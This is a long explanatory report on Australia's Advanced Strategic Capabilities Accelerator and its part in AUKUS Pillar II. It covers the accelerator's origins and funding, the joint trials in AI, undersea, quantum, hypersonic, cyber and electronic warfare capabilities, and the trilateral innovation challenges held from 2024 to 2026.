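# ASCA and Australia's part in AUKUS Pillar II advanced capabilities

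## How Pillar II and ASCA were set up, 2021 to 2023

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced AUKUS, a security partnership, on 15 September 2021. It has two parts. Pillar I is the programme to give Australia conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced military technology that the three countries want to develop and field together, such as uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs) and hypersonic missiles. The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator (ASCA) is a body in Australia's Department of Defence that turns new technology into military capability. It opened on 1 July 2023 and runs Australia's side of Pillar II's innovation challenges, which are joint competitions for companies and researchers.

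Pillar II and ASCA came from different decisions and have separate funding, and Pillar II had been running for almost two years when ASCA opened. ASCA runs the public competitions, but it isn't quite Australia's Pillar II office.

### From four technology areas to eight working groups

In September 2021 the three leaders named four areas for joint work: cyber capabilities, artificial intelligence, quantum technologies and additional undersea capabilities. A Joint Steering Group for Advanced Capabilities, which first met at the Pentagon on 9 December 2021, was responsible for turning that list into a programme. A second steering group handles the submarines. According to the UK Government's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings*, the advanced capabilities group committed to settling a programme of work by early 2022 and discussed adding other technologies.

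Four more areas followed within months, listed in a White House fact sheet of 5 April 2022, *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022). Hypersonics and electronic warfare are technologies, while innovation and information sharing are functions that support the other areas. Each of the eight areas has a working group of officials from all three countries.

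| Working group | Named in | First aims, as of April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | 2021 | Joint work on autonomous underwater vehicles, with trials in 2023 |
| Quantum technologies | 2021 | Positioning, navigation and timing, with trials over three years |
| Artificial intelligence and autonomy | 2021 | Faster and more precise decisions; systems that keep working in contested environments |
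| Advanced cyber | 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities | 2022 | Faster development of manoeuvring missiles that fly at five times the speed of sound or more, and of defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | 2022 | Shared tools and techniques for fighting over the electromagnetic spectrum |
| Innovation | 2022 | Quicker military use of commercial technology |
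| Information sharing | 2022 | Freer exchange of sensitive information, first of all for the other groups |

The steering group sits above the working groups and below a Senior Officials Group, in which the three national security advisers review progress and give direction. Pillar I has the same structure, with its own nine working groups.

The eight Pillar II groups were still at work in May 2024, when Nicastro (2024) described them for the US Congress in *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)*. He warned that each group might operate in its own way and that secrecy might limit what the public could learn about them. He also listed two open questions for Congress: how much money, if any, to give Pillar II specifically, and how to measure its progress. The Australian Department of Defence listed the same six technology areas in 2026.

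Nicastro gave examples of organisations that the innovation group might bring together. The Australian one was the Defence Science and Technology Group, the department's research arm, rather than ASCA, which had been open for ten months and was well suited to the group.

### Why Australia built an accelerator

Before ASCA, Australian companies and universities with an idea for the military mostly went to two programmes, the Defence Innovation Hub and the Next Generation Technologies Fund. The complaint against both was that they turned few good ideas into equipment. In August 2023, The Strategist's *Accelerating defence innovation into ADF service* (2023) counted more than 150 Hub contracts and more than A$240 million invested. Two of the resulting products, SYPAQ's cardboard drone and DefendTex's Drone40, went to Ukraine for use against Russia's invasion, but the Australian Defence Force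 (ADF) had neither in its own stores. According to the article, the problem was adoption rather than invention, because the programmes did not match the needs of major projects and, where they did, Defence was reluctant to buy once the grant ended. Probity rules also kept serving personnel out of discussions, so the equipment's eventual users had little say in it.

That verdict was premature for at least one project, a large UUV called Ghost Shark. The Fund had been paying for it, and ASCA was to take over the funding, according to EX2's *ASPI report Defence's budget falling over next three years*. By 2026, Ghost Shark was on the government's list of significant investments in new technology.

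Ministers announced ASCA on 28 April 2023. In *Government announces most significant reshaping of Defence innovation in decades* (Australian Department of Defence, 2023), they said that the Defence Strategic Review had found the Hub and the Fund "no longer fit for purpose". Little of the reasoning behind that finding is public. Stephen Smith and Angus Houston led the review, and the technology chapter of its public version, *National Defence* (Australian Department of Defence, 2023), mentions neither programme. The reasoning may well be in the longer classified version. An independent review of Defence innovation was also told to examine these two programmes in particular, but the copy from the Australian Department of Defence (2023) has sections blacked out.

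The idea for ASCA came from the governing Labor Party, which had promised an Advanced Strategic Research Agency at the previous election, modelled on the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). The Australian Government recorded ASCA in its budget as the delivery of that promise. Smith and Houston added a view on where ASCA should sit. They wanted "an unencumbered entity outside of Defence" that would take its priorities from the department's force designers and work with industry on solutions.

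The government put ASCA inside Defence instead. Three senior people would guide it: the Vice Chief of the Defence Force, the Chief Defence Scientist and the head of the Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, which buys and maintains the military's equipment. Ministers defended putting it there as faster, because ASCA could open by 1 July and then spend 18 months working out how to operate. Professor Emily Hilder became its interim head.

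ASCA could prove that a product worked, but the acquisition group, long a weak point, would still do most of the buying. The Strategist had little faith in the group. Its major projects had accumulated a combined 405 months of delay, and it had once taken 587 days to deliver an off-the-shelf safety beacon. Pat Conroy, the defence industry minister, had promised that an acquisition programme would be ready to fund products that proved successful. Critics replied that unless project directors committed in advance to buying such products, the exercise was just for show.

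### The money

The government promised ASCA A$3.4 billion over ten years. Ministers described A$591 million of this, a little over a sixth, as additional to what Defence already planned to spend on innovation. EX2, an Australian publication on defence innovation, put the addition at A$557.5 million. Defence had to meet the whole cost from its existing resources, so even the additional money was new only to innovation. Brandon How reported in *Defence commits $151m to AUKUS pillar two* that the money would come out of other Defence projects.

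Most of the funding would also come late. The Australian Department of Defence's *The Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator is up and running* (2023) put funding for the first four years at A$748 million, an average of A$187 million a year. That leaves about A$440 million a year for the following six years.

Pillar II had its own, much smaller allocation in the same budget, A$151.6 million over four years. The department's budget papers did not show this amount separately, so How found it in a ministerial statement. Smith and Houston gave a larger figure, A$1.9 billion over the decade to 2032–33, and listed it among commitments that the government of the day had announced without increasing the defence budget to pay for them.

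By April 2026, planned spending on ASCA had grown to as much as A$4.3 billion over ten years, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *2026 Integrated Investment Program* (2026). That is about 1 per cent of planned investment in military capability. ASCA's annual spending is harder to establish because the department's *Portfolio Budget Statements* (2026) have separate lines for defence science and the submarines but none for ASCA. The best substitute is the running total of contracts ASCA has signed, more than 125 worth over A$400 million altogether, though this doesn't show how much it has paid.

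### What ASCA does, and whom it copied

The programme's first priorities were hypersonics, directed energy (lasers and similar weapons), trusted autonomy, quantum technology, information warfare and long-range fires. In July 2023, ASCA made a more modest first request to industry. It asked for Australian alternatives to drones from the Chinese maker DJI, because Defence no longer accepted the security risk of using them. ASCA received more than 250 responses.

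Its work has since settled into three programmes, which the Australian Department of Defence described in 2026:

- Missions aim to put a working product in the hands of the forces, typically within three years. In Mission Talon-Strike, ASCA invested A$20.8 million with the Australian company Innovaero to certify and deliver a loitering munition for the Army, a weapon that circles over an area until it has a target.
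- The Innovation Incubation Program looks for things that companies can quickly adapt, test and demonstrate. Its Undersea Navigation Challenge of 2025 set aside more than A$6 million for three companies to help autonomous underwater vehicles find their way without GPS. The AUKUS challenges belong to this programme too.
- The Emerging and Disruptive Technologies Program pays for long-term research that might lead to later missions. It has put more than A$125 million into contracts on decision advantage, information warfare and quantum technologies.

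ASCA's design draws openly on three Pentagon organisations. DefenseScoop's *Australia looks to DOD in shaping its new Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator* quotes Tanya Monro, Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, describing the mix to a Washington audience in 2023. She said it had quite a bit of the Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons; "a lot of" DARPA, which funds risky research; and "a sprinkling of" the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU).

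DIU is the smallest part of that mix, and it became ASCA's American partner in the AUKUS challenges. The Pentagon founded it in Silicon Valley in 2015 to bring commercial technology into military use. The British partner was at first the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which had funded outside ideas for the Ministry of Defence since 2016. UK Defence Innovation (UKDI) launched in July 2025 and absorbed DASA, because the ministry wanted its scattered innovation teams in one organisation. The three agencies match only loosely. Of ASCA's three programmes, only incubation does much that resembles DIU's work, while missions and long-term research have more in common with DARPA.

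### Who holds Pillar II in Canberra

The Australian department's policy division for AUKUS advanced capabilities oversees Pillar II as a whole and deals with the other two governments. The wider policy group is also responsible for the export rules on which the cooperation depends. Since September 2024 Australia has had a licence-free environment for defence trade with its two partners, and the department judges the arrangement partly by whether the number of permits it processes falls each year. The Defence Science and Technology Group, which has a budget of A$554 million for 2026–27, does much of the research. The Navy, Army and Air Force supply the crews and platforms for trials and have to operate whatever capabilities result. The acquisition group, which a new Defence Delivery Agency will take over in July 2027, handles larger purchases.

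Smith and Houston recommended giving one senior official sole responsibility for Pillar II and another sole responsibility for guided weapons, and the government agreed to both. Three years later, the chart of senior leaders in the Australian Department of Defence's budget statements included the guided weapons chief. Nobody on the chart had a title that mentioned Pillar II, so whoever leads that work holds a less senior position.

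ASCA's own share is narrower than its official description suggests. The Australian Government's *Advanced Strategic Capabilities Accelerator*, an entry in the public directory of federal bodies, has the National Defence Strategy and Pillar II together driving ASCA's priorities. It adds that ASCA does not develop capability itself and instead connects the people who do. The first half of this is only partly right. Hypersonics, quantum technology and autonomy were on both ASCA's first list and Pillar II's, but undersea warfare, the field in which Pillar II would later place its first signature project, was missing from ASCA's. (Defence added it to its innovation priorities in 2026.)

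In Monro's account, ASCA also started from national needs when it chose its problems, and treated AUKUS as one way of meeting those needs. The Vice Chief of the Defence Force endorsed a set of problem statements, and officials then worked out which of them "press an AUKUS button" and which Australia would tackle alone or with others.

Contracts under ASCA's two AUKUS challenges, on electronic warfare and undersea communications, are worth roughly A$14 million, or 3 to 4 per cent of the about A$400 million that ASCA has committed. This share somewhat understates the overlap, since national projects such as the navigation challenge could also serve Pillar II. But the Australian Department of Defence describes ASCA's role in Pillar II modestly, saying that ASCA will "support" the joint development of capabilities that the partnership has chosen.

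### The move to the Vice Chief's group

The National Defence Strategy of April 2024 raised the possibility that ASCA would one day serve other national security agencies as well, which might have moved it further from the armed forces. Brandon How, in *Govt eyes future ASCA expansion*, saw this as a step towards the DARPA model. In early 2025, however, the government brought ASCA closer to the armed forces by moving it into the group of the Vice Chief of the Defence Force and replacing Hilder with a military head, Hugh Meggitt. Meggitt had been in charge of modernising Australia's special operations forces. He was a brigadier when ministers announced the choice and a major general by the time ASCA recorded the appointment, which took effect on 17 February 2025.

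EX2's *ASCA gets new chief and is moved into VCDF Group* reports that Conroy explained the move as the end of a necessary period of learning. ASCA would now work more closely with the people who use the equipment, and operational needs would directly inform its investments. The Vice Chief had been endorsing ASCA's problem statements since 2023, so the move partly formalised an existing relationship. It also went some way towards what Smith and Houston had asked for, because it put ASCA in the same group as the department's force designers, who decide what the ADF needs. ASCA was still separate from the people who buy the equipment.

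## Joint work in each technology area, 2022 to 2026

Almost everything the three governments have published about their joint work concerns trials. Every result in *Capability achievements*, the Australian Department of Defence's list of what Pillar II has done, comes from an exercise, an experiment or a test. Defence scientists and the armed forces ran most of these trials. Public records show ASCA working in two of the six technology areas, undersea capabilities and electronic warfare.

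### Artificial intelligence and autonomy

The AI in this programme mostly identifies military targets in sensor data and steers uncrewed vehicles. Both tasks are harder for a coalition, because a model that one country builds for its own drone may not run on another country's, and any model may miss a type of vehicle that was not in its training data. The working group's main project is Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT), which combines tools from all three countries. In December 2023 the defence ministers said that RAAIT would provide software for force protection, precision targeting and surveillance, and that national programmes would start to adopt it in 2024.

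The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organised the first trial, which took place in April 2023 at Upavon, an airfield in Wiltshire, England. According to the US Department of Defense's *AUKUS Partners Demonstrate Advanced Capabilities Trial*, systems from the three countries worked together as a swarm to detect and track military targets in real time. Seapower's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* says more than 70 people were involved and lists a British Blue Bear Ghost drone, an Australian CT220 drone, a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle and a Viking uncrewed ground vehicle. A hired self-propelled gun and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc were also present, presumably as targets.

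The Upavon trial was new in that specialists retrained the models while the drones were in the air. Forces News reported in *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023) that this was meant to help the models recognise known targets better and identify ones that had only just appeared. The three countries also exchanged models and used them on one another's drones, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). In a war, this might let all three forces respond to an unfamiliar enemy vehicle during a mission. Neither government's announcement gives a detection rate or a count of false alarms, so it's hard to tell how much the retraining helped.

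The second trial, in South Australia in October 2023, tested whether uncrewed ground vehicles could keep working under attack. It was called TORVICE, short for Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment. A spokesperson told Janes that the UK supplied two Vikings, and the US supplied a Jeep and two Ford Raptors with a US Army autonomy system. The unarmed vehicles stood in for mobile missile launchers and other military robots. They had to finish their missions and stay connected to their network while Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers and disrupted their navigation and timing. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024) describes the trial as a success but doesn't report how the vehicles coped with each kind of attack.

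In February and March 2024 the work moved to Project Convergence, a large experiment that the US Army leads in California. Several uncrewed systems from each country shared airspace, and a joint team retrained the AI and installed it on them, according to Janes' *AUKUS partners conduct AI enabled UAV trials*. The team also ran algorithms in sequence, first to help find targets and then to help decide what to do about them. Inside Unmanned Systems reports in *AUKUS Tests Autonomous, AI-enabled Sensing Systems* that the purpose was to shorten the time between sensing a target and responding to it. Dstl called this the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in a real-time military environment, presumably meaning the first under AUKUS.

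The most demanding test so far was in July 2025 at Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. Air, land and sea vehicles used the RAAIT software to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing in the Shoalwater Bay Training Area, with simulated strikes. In March 2026 the partners flew drones over Salisbury Plain in England and passed mission and sensor data through a shared command hub in near real time. The trials had grown from recognising vehicles at an airfield to supporting a mock battle, but the public evidence still comes from exercises. Ministers promised that national programmes would adopt the software in 2024, but the Australian department lists no published result showing that they did.

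#### Testing and human control

Officials have said more about testing than about human control. Kimberly Sablon, who led trusted AI and autonomy at the US Department of Defense, said after TORVICE that the partners had done "rigorous red teaming" at the first trial, meaning that they attacked their own systems to find weaknesses. TORVICE was also a test of this kind. Shane Canney of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group said getting trusted robots to the armed forces "safely and ethically" was a priority. His colleague Robert Hunjet, who leads the group's AI programme, told Powell, in *New global frictions drive push to AI world*, that Defence would use AI responsibly and in line with international humanitarian law.

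These commitments don't specify what the software may do without a person's approval. The most relevant example is Shoalwater Bay, where a military headquarters directed the missions, but the department doesn't explain whether people there had to approve each simulated strike or only gave general orders.

#### Finding submarines from the air

In December 2023 the ministers announced that the three forces had demonstrated common algorithms for processing data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that pick up sound under water. They said the forces would deploy the algorithms on several systems, including the P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys to hunt submarines. A P-8A crew may have to listen to many buoys at once. iTnews' *AUKUS partners to expand AI in submarine tracking* quotes the ministers as expecting "timely high-volume data analysis".

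An Australian P-8A first carried the algorithms at Talisman Sabre in July 2025, about 19 months later. According to the Australian department, the algorithms let forces locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. The department gives no times or error rates, and doesn't say whether the software stayed on the aircraft after the exercise. Australia already operates the P-8A, so the joint software could enter service without a new vehicle, but it has been publicly reported only as a demonstration.

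No public record shows ASCA taking part in this AI work. ASCA had not opened at the time of the first trial, and Australian accounts of the later trials name the Defence Science and Technology Group. Trusted autonomy was among ASCA's first priorities, but as a national programme rather than an AUKUS one.

### Undersea capabilities

In Pillar II, "undersea capabilities" covers everything that works under water except crewed submarines. Uncrewed underwater vehicles (UUVs) can search for submarines or mines, gather intelligence, and inspect cables and pipelines on the seabed. The three countries agreed to test UUVs together and to develop ways to launch them from a submarine's torpedo tubes and recover them. This launch and recovery work would let existing submarines send UUVs on strike or surveillance missions. The Australian department's list includes no results from it.

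The partners have done more joint work on protecting seabed infrastructure. The first public exercise, announced in November 2023, combined this task with trials of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. In a later round, British, Australian and American teams worked on sharing and interpreting data from remotely operated and autonomous vehicles, and the Royal Navy (2025) planned to use the lessons at Talisman Sabre that year. By the summer of 2026 the cooperation was closer. The Royal Navy (2026) reported that at an exercise called Lanternfish, British sailors ran several missions with Gavia underwater vehicles, one at night, and used Australian equipment when they needed it.

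Australia and the United States held another trial off Hawaii in July 2026, during the multinational exercise RIMPAC. According to Naval Today's *Australia and US test subsea and seabed warfare capabilities* (2026), a HUGIN Superior autonomous vehicle and a remotely operated vehicle searched part of the exercise area, operating from the Australian support ship ADV Guidance. The partners also used Rock Lobster, a relay that passes messages through the water as sound, to show that Australian and American underwater communications could work together. L3Harris developed the relay with the Australian Navy and the Defence Science and Technology Group.

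On 13 September 2026 the United States and the UK launched an unarmed Mk 48 torpedo from XV Excalibur, the Royal Navy's experimental extra-large UUV, at a test range in Scotland. The aim was to prove the connection between weapon and vehicle, according to Rafidiarimanda's *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (2026). Australia had helped to develop the torpedo but didn't conduct the test.

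Getting equipment into service has taken longer than officials hoped. In April 2024 they told C4ISRNET that new capabilities could reach the three navies that year (*AUKUS allies developing undersea capabilities they can field this year*, 2024). Some may have done so in secret, but the first public delivery date is 2027, for the signature project on UUV payloads and enabling systems. That project was announced in May 2026, but its origins are earlier. The United States Studies Centre, a research institute in Sydney, found that the Pentagon had already asked for US$10 million in its 2024 budget for UUV payloads for three-nation missions.

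Ministers name ASCA as one of the developers of payloads for Australia's vehicles, and its AUKUS competition funds undersea communications prototypes from three Australian companies.

### Maritime Big Play

The largest joint trials at sea are part of a series called Maritime Big Play. Its main purpose is to test whether one country's equipment can work with another's. The series appears to have grown out of a plan for maritime autonomy exercises that the defence ministers announced in December 2023.

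The earliest exercise with published results took place in October 2024 around Jervis Bay, New South Wales, as part of Australia's Exercise Autonomous Warrior. Majumdar reports in *AUKUS partners test unmanned maritime systems, associated technologies* that hundreds of military and industry participants operated 30 systems from the three countries, including Ghost Shark, a large Australian uncrewed underwater vehicle. People at Jervis Bay and in the United States controlled vehicles off each other's coasts.

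In 2025 the series expanded to trials in Australia, Poland, Portugal and the United States. The Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes as they look ahead* (2026) reports that during Talisman Sabre, personnel in Australia operated an extra-large underwater vehicle in the UK. Japan helped test a secure link for launching a drone from thousands of kilometres away, and the drone then collected targeting data. Japan and the AUKUS partners also sent tasks to a large uncrewed underwater vehicle by sound, which is useful because radio signals travel badly through seawater. In Portugal, crews practised commanding several kinds of uncrewed system.

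Late in the year, more than 200 military personnel, scientists and industry staff met on Australia's east coast to test around 30 capabilities in a tactical setting. Companies adapted their equipment during the exercise. The Australian department says the lessons will help the three forces use one another's systems at great distances, but it doesn't list the lessons.

Remote control of a partner's vehicle is a useful demonstration, but routine fleet use is harder if every type of vehicle has its own control software, because a force must train people on each one and find a way to combine the results. The Royal Navy therefore set three goals for 2026: a shared approach to command-and-control software, leading to a common system for managing many kinds of vehicle; a common baseline for using autonomous equipment; and a test environment that simulates real operations.

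The next big exercise ran from 5 to 25 October 2026 off Southern California. The hosts were the US Pacific Fleet, the US Marine Corps and the US Navy's information warfare research centre in San Diego, according to Felstead, in *UK to lead sensor work for UUVs under AUKUS partnership* (2026). Crewed and uncrewed systems worked together on four problems:

- finding submarines
- attacking targets
- resupplying forces under threat
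- operating on and near the seabed.

The UK led the submarine hunt and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two practice targets. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) describes software that two UKDI-funded British companies showed there. SEA's tool predicts how well underwater communications will work in given sea conditions. Decision Analysis Services' program lets underwater vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a command centre, so they can carry on when communications fail.

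Australia used the occasion to reveal payloads for three of its uncrewed vehicles: Ghost Shark, a second UUV called Speartooth, and Bluebottle. The Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) lists supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as examples. Only some of the payloads went to San Diego, and the ministers didn't specify which. They credited the development to the Navy, the Defence Science and Technology Group, ASCA and industry, without separating out ASCA's contribution.

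The Australian Navy is now receiving Ghost Shark vehicles from a factory in New South Wales, under a purchase worth A$1.7 billion. Australia is buying them through its own programme. Pillar II contributes to the payloads and to working with partners, but the public evidence for both still comes from trials rather than from capabilities in service.

Few findings from October are available. Naval Today's *Three new sensor payloads to help AUKUS UUVs detect underwater threats* (2026) describes the British equipment in detail but does not say whether the force found its two practice targets. Neither that article nor the Australian ministers' announcement mentions the common control system that the Royal Navy had wanted to advance during the year.

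### Quantum technologies

Quantum devices use the behaviour of atoms and light to measure things very precisely. Pillar II focuses on their use in positioning, navigation and timing. A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the time signals take to arrive, but an enemy can jam those signals, and they don't reach a submarine at depth. Precise clocks and sensors on board could help a vessel or aircraft navigate without them, and could let a submarine stay hidden for longer.

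The three countries coordinate this research through the AUKUS Quantum Arrangement, which planned trials and experiments up to 2025. In 2023 the United States Studies Centre could find no clear public deliverables. The main published result is from June and July 2025, when scientists at the US Naval Research Laboratory in Washington compared four Australian and four American optical atomic clocks. The Australian department counts this as an AUKUS trial but mentions no British clock. It hasn't published how the clocks ranked. The results will inform an analysis of how Defence might use such clocks, so this area is the furthest from putting equipment into service.

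ASCA also funds quantum research, but as a national programme. Its long-term research contracts total at least A$125 million, only part of which goes to quantum technologies. No public record connects ASCA to the clock trial.

### Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities

Hypersonic missiles are difficult to stop because they fly fast and low and can manoeuvre, which leaves a defender little time to detect them and predict their path. They are also difficult to develop, and limited flight testing slows progress. The main joint project is an agreement to conduct more flight tests.

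The Pentagon announced the Hypersonic Flight Test and Experimentation project, or HyFliTE, on 18 November 2024. Albon reports in *Pentagon announces hypersonic testing pact with UK, Australia* (2024) that the partners plan up to six joint flight test campaigns by 2028, with a funding pool of US$252 million. This is about US$42 million per campaign if all six go ahead and cost the same. The partners will share test facilities and technical information to test more often, and the work covers missiles and defences against them. The announcement gave no details of the individual campaigns.

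Australia and the United States have done hypersonic research together for more than 15 years. In 2020 they began SCIFiRE, a project to develop a missile that could fly at five times the speed of sound and be carried by a fighter aircraft. That work contributed to the US Air Force's Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile. HyFliTE extends this partnership to the UK. Australia can offer test ranges, which Nicastro noted analysts had expected to be important in the first projects.

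The first HyFliTE flight took place in July 2025. It tested key equipment and parts of the test programme to reduce the risk in later flights. The Australian department doesn't report what flew or how fast, and it lists no separate result for defences against hypersonic missiles. It expects multiple flights in the three countries between 2026 and 2028. HyFliTE is a programme of experiments, so each country would still have to decide what missiles to buy even if every flight succeeded.

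No public record gives ASCA a part in HyFliTE.

### Advanced cyber

The public knows less about cyber than about any other area. The United States Studies Centre found no announcements of progress by August 2023. In December that year, the ministers said the partners were working with important suppliers to their navies and deploying tools to improve the suppliers' security and to give the governments more information about threats to AUKUS.

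This is defensive work, and Nicastro concluded in 2024 that the area appeared to focus on cybersecurity. The partners would have good reason not to announce any work on attacking other countries' networks. The Australian department's results page describes no cyber work, and cyber is the only one of the six areas without a fact sheet there. ASCA funds research on information warfare, a related field, but no public record shows ASCA taking part in the AUKUS cyber work.

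### Electronic warfare

Electronic warfare involves jamming an enemy's radio and radar signals, protecting one's own, and locating the enemy from its transmissions. By August 2023 the three countries had announced only their initial aim of sharing tools and techniques.

ASCA's role is clearest in this area because it launched the main public activity, an innovation challenge, with its British and American counterparts in March 2024. The challenge funded prototypes from two Australian companies, Advanced Design Technology and PentenAmio. According to Janes, both companies demonstrated systems during the Maritime Big Play exercise that began in late 2025. The systems should be able to operate independently or alongside British and American forces. The rest of the working group's programme is not public, and the demonstrations do not mean that either company's system is in service.

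## The joint innovation challenges, 2024 to 2026

On 1 December 2023 the three defence ministers announced a series of innovation challenges under Pillar II, each on one military problem. ASCA, DASA (now part of UKDI) and DIU would run them jointly.

The three bodies have run two joint challenges so far, one on electronic warfare and one on undersea communications. The first consisted of three separate national competitions on the same subject. In the second, the three bodies judged the entries together but signed and paid for contracts separately.

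| | Australia | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic warfare winners, 2024 | Advanced Design Technology, Inovor Technologies, Penten | Amiosec, Autonomous Devices, Roke Manor Research, University of Liverpool | Distributed Spectrum |
| Funding | More than A$8 million, for two of the three | Up to £1.92 million | US$150,000 |
| Undersea winners, announced in 2026 | BAE Systems Australia, L3Harris, Mission Systems | A-2i, Decision Analysis Services, MSI Transducers, SEA | Florida Atlantic University |
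| Funding | A$6.2 million | £3 million | US$1 million |

### Electronic warfare, 2024

The first challenge opened in late March 2024, and Australian applicants had seven weeks to respond. The problem was how to use radio, radar and other electromagnetic signals to target an enemy while making it harder for the enemy to do the same. DASA's *AUKUS Electronic Warfare Challenge* (2024) divided targeting into six steps: find a target, fix its location, track it, choose a weapon or jammer, use it, and assess the effect.

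Applicants could work on any of these steps. DASA suggested better sensors, ways to attack enemy communications, tools for managing crowded frequencies, and deception, which hides or disguises a force's own signals. It also suggested "closed loop targeting", in which sensor data directs weapons at machine speed within limits set before the mission. It wanted cheap, disposable and highly autonomous equipment.

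Each country had its own rules and funding. Only businesses registered and based in the UK could enter the British competition, and they had to demonstrate an advanced prototype within 12 months. DIU instead offered a cash prize, which the National Security Innovation Network's *DIU Presents* (2024) put at US$150,000. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Launch AUKUS Pillar II’s first trilateral innovation challenge* (2024), each country would choose winners to suit its own priorities, and all three would then have access to the best solutions. The British, however, planned to have Australian and American experts help assess the proposals they received.

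Across the three countries, 173 companies applied. Ministers announced the eight winners in London on 26 September 2024 (DefenseScoop, *AUKUS shares results of inaugural Electronic Warfare Challenge*, 2024). The American winner, Distributed Spectrum, makes cheap radio sensors and used the challenge to work out how hundreds or thousands of them could monitor large areas of the Pacific. The company had started at a hackathon run by part of DIU and had already won more than US$1.5 million in defence contracts, ten times the value of the prize.

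Australia put more money into the next stage through 12-month ASCA contracts with Advanced Design Technology and Penten (now PentenAmio), together worth more than A$8 million. ASCA dates the contracts to January 2025, although the Australian Department of Defence (2025) gave February. ASCA hasn't announced a contract for the third winner, Inovor. The prototypes had to meet the ADF's operating requirements, according to ASCA's *AUKUS Electronic Warfare Innovation Challenge*, so this was largely a national project that began with an AUKUS competition.

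Both companies took part in Maritime Big Play in August 2025, Advanced Design Technology with a payload called Grasshopper and PentenAmio with a system called Next Generation Electronic Deception. They tested the same systems again in the exercise that began late that year, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). Neither ASCA nor the department has published how well the systems performed or announced an order for them. DASA had wanted the challenge to deliver "impactful solutions by 2025". Australia had two prototypes by then, which is quick for defence procurement, but no publicly known equipment in service.

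### Undersea communications and control, 2025

The second challenge opened on 31 March 2025 and was about getting a team of UUVs to work together. A control centre plans a mission and sends it to the vehicles. If one fails, the others should divide its tasks among themselves and report the new plan. This is difficult because the vehicles have no good way of communicating with each other. Sound travels a long way through water but carries little data, while light carries a lot of data but only over short distances.

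DASA's *AUKUS Maritime Innovation Challenge 2025* (2025) listed five capabilities that the partners wanted:

- near real-time communication between undersea vehicles
- near real-time communication from the vehicles to command systems
- the same kind of link between equipment on the seabed, the vehicles and command systems
- a system that gives each task to the most suitable vehicle as conditions change
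- good range and efficient use of bandwidth, even when the enemy interferes or many systems are transmitting.

A company could apply with an answer to only one of these. The partners didn't want new sensors, batteries or ways of recovering vehicles. They encouraged applicants to follow a draft NATO standard, STANAG 4817, for connecting uncrewed vehicles to control systems. If companies follow it, the three navies should have less trouble with vehicles that each need their own control software.

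The three bodies received more than 275 submissions, according to the Australian Department of Defence. The eight known winners make up just under 3 per cent of those submissions.

ASCA's three contracts cover navigation data for undersea vehicles and communications between the vehicles and command systems. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) says the results will support the signature project, which ministers announced 14 months after the challenge began.

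SEA, another of the winners, has software for predicting underwater communications that helps users choose the best frequency and where to place their equipment. ADS's *SEA wins UKDI contract for 2025 AUKUS Maritime Innovation Challenge* (2026) notes that the software draws on a noise-forecasting system that the Royal Navy already uses. This probably gives SEA an easier route into service than a company with no existing naval customer.

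Florida Atlantic University is working with Hydromea, a Swiss company, on a system that would use sound to send commands over long distances and visible light to send larger amounts of data between nearby vehicles. The team will test it in Switzerland and Florida before field demonstrations off Australia (Galoustian, 2026, *FAU Receives DIU Grant to Transform Underwater Robotic Communication*). The university's award is the only American one from the 2025 round on the public record.

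### From submission to demonstration

Suppose that a small Australian company had an idea for an underwater modem in April 2025. The competition document and DASA's *AUKUS Maritime Innovation Challenge 2025 Clarification Questions* (2025) set out what would happen to it:

1. The company fills in a short Stage 1 form that describes the modem and gives a rough cost for a prototype. It can send the form through the Australian, British or American portal, and its choice has no effect on the evaluation. Companies from other countries can enter too, provided they are able to supply their technology to the AUKUS nations.
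2. Evaluators from all three countries assess the form and make a joint decision. They consider whether the modem would improve on existing technology, whether the company could build it in a year, and whether it would be value for money. The timetable allowed them four weeks.
3. If the modem passes, one of the three countries may invite the company to Stage 2. The company can decline but can't choose the country, so the invitation might come from the UK rather than Australia.
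4. The company submits a full proposal to that country, with detailed costs, a project plan and a list of risks. Evaluators from all three countries take part again, but they use criteria set by the country that sent the invitation.
5. If the proposal succeeds, the company signs one contract, with that country, and has 12 months to build a prototype. Naval personnel follow the work and give feedback.
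6. The company demonstrates the prototype at a multinational exercise. Its proposal has to include the cost of taking part, and nobody guarantees that the vehicle it would most like to use will be there.

If the inviting country rejects the full proposal at step 4, the other two can't consider it for other funding, because the information-sharing agreements don't allow them to share it for that purpose. This is a weakness in the process, since a good modem could go unfunded because one country ran short of money.

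The rules allowed funding to cross borders. The UK gave one of its four contracts to MSI Transducers, a company near Boston, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The company could not have entered the British competition in 2024.

#### Who owns the result, and who might buy it

Before the contract, the governments can use a company's submission only to evaluate it and run the challenge. The company keeps the intellectual property in whatever it develops under the contract, but all three governments, including the two that didn't pay, get rights to use the final deliverables for government and defence purposes.

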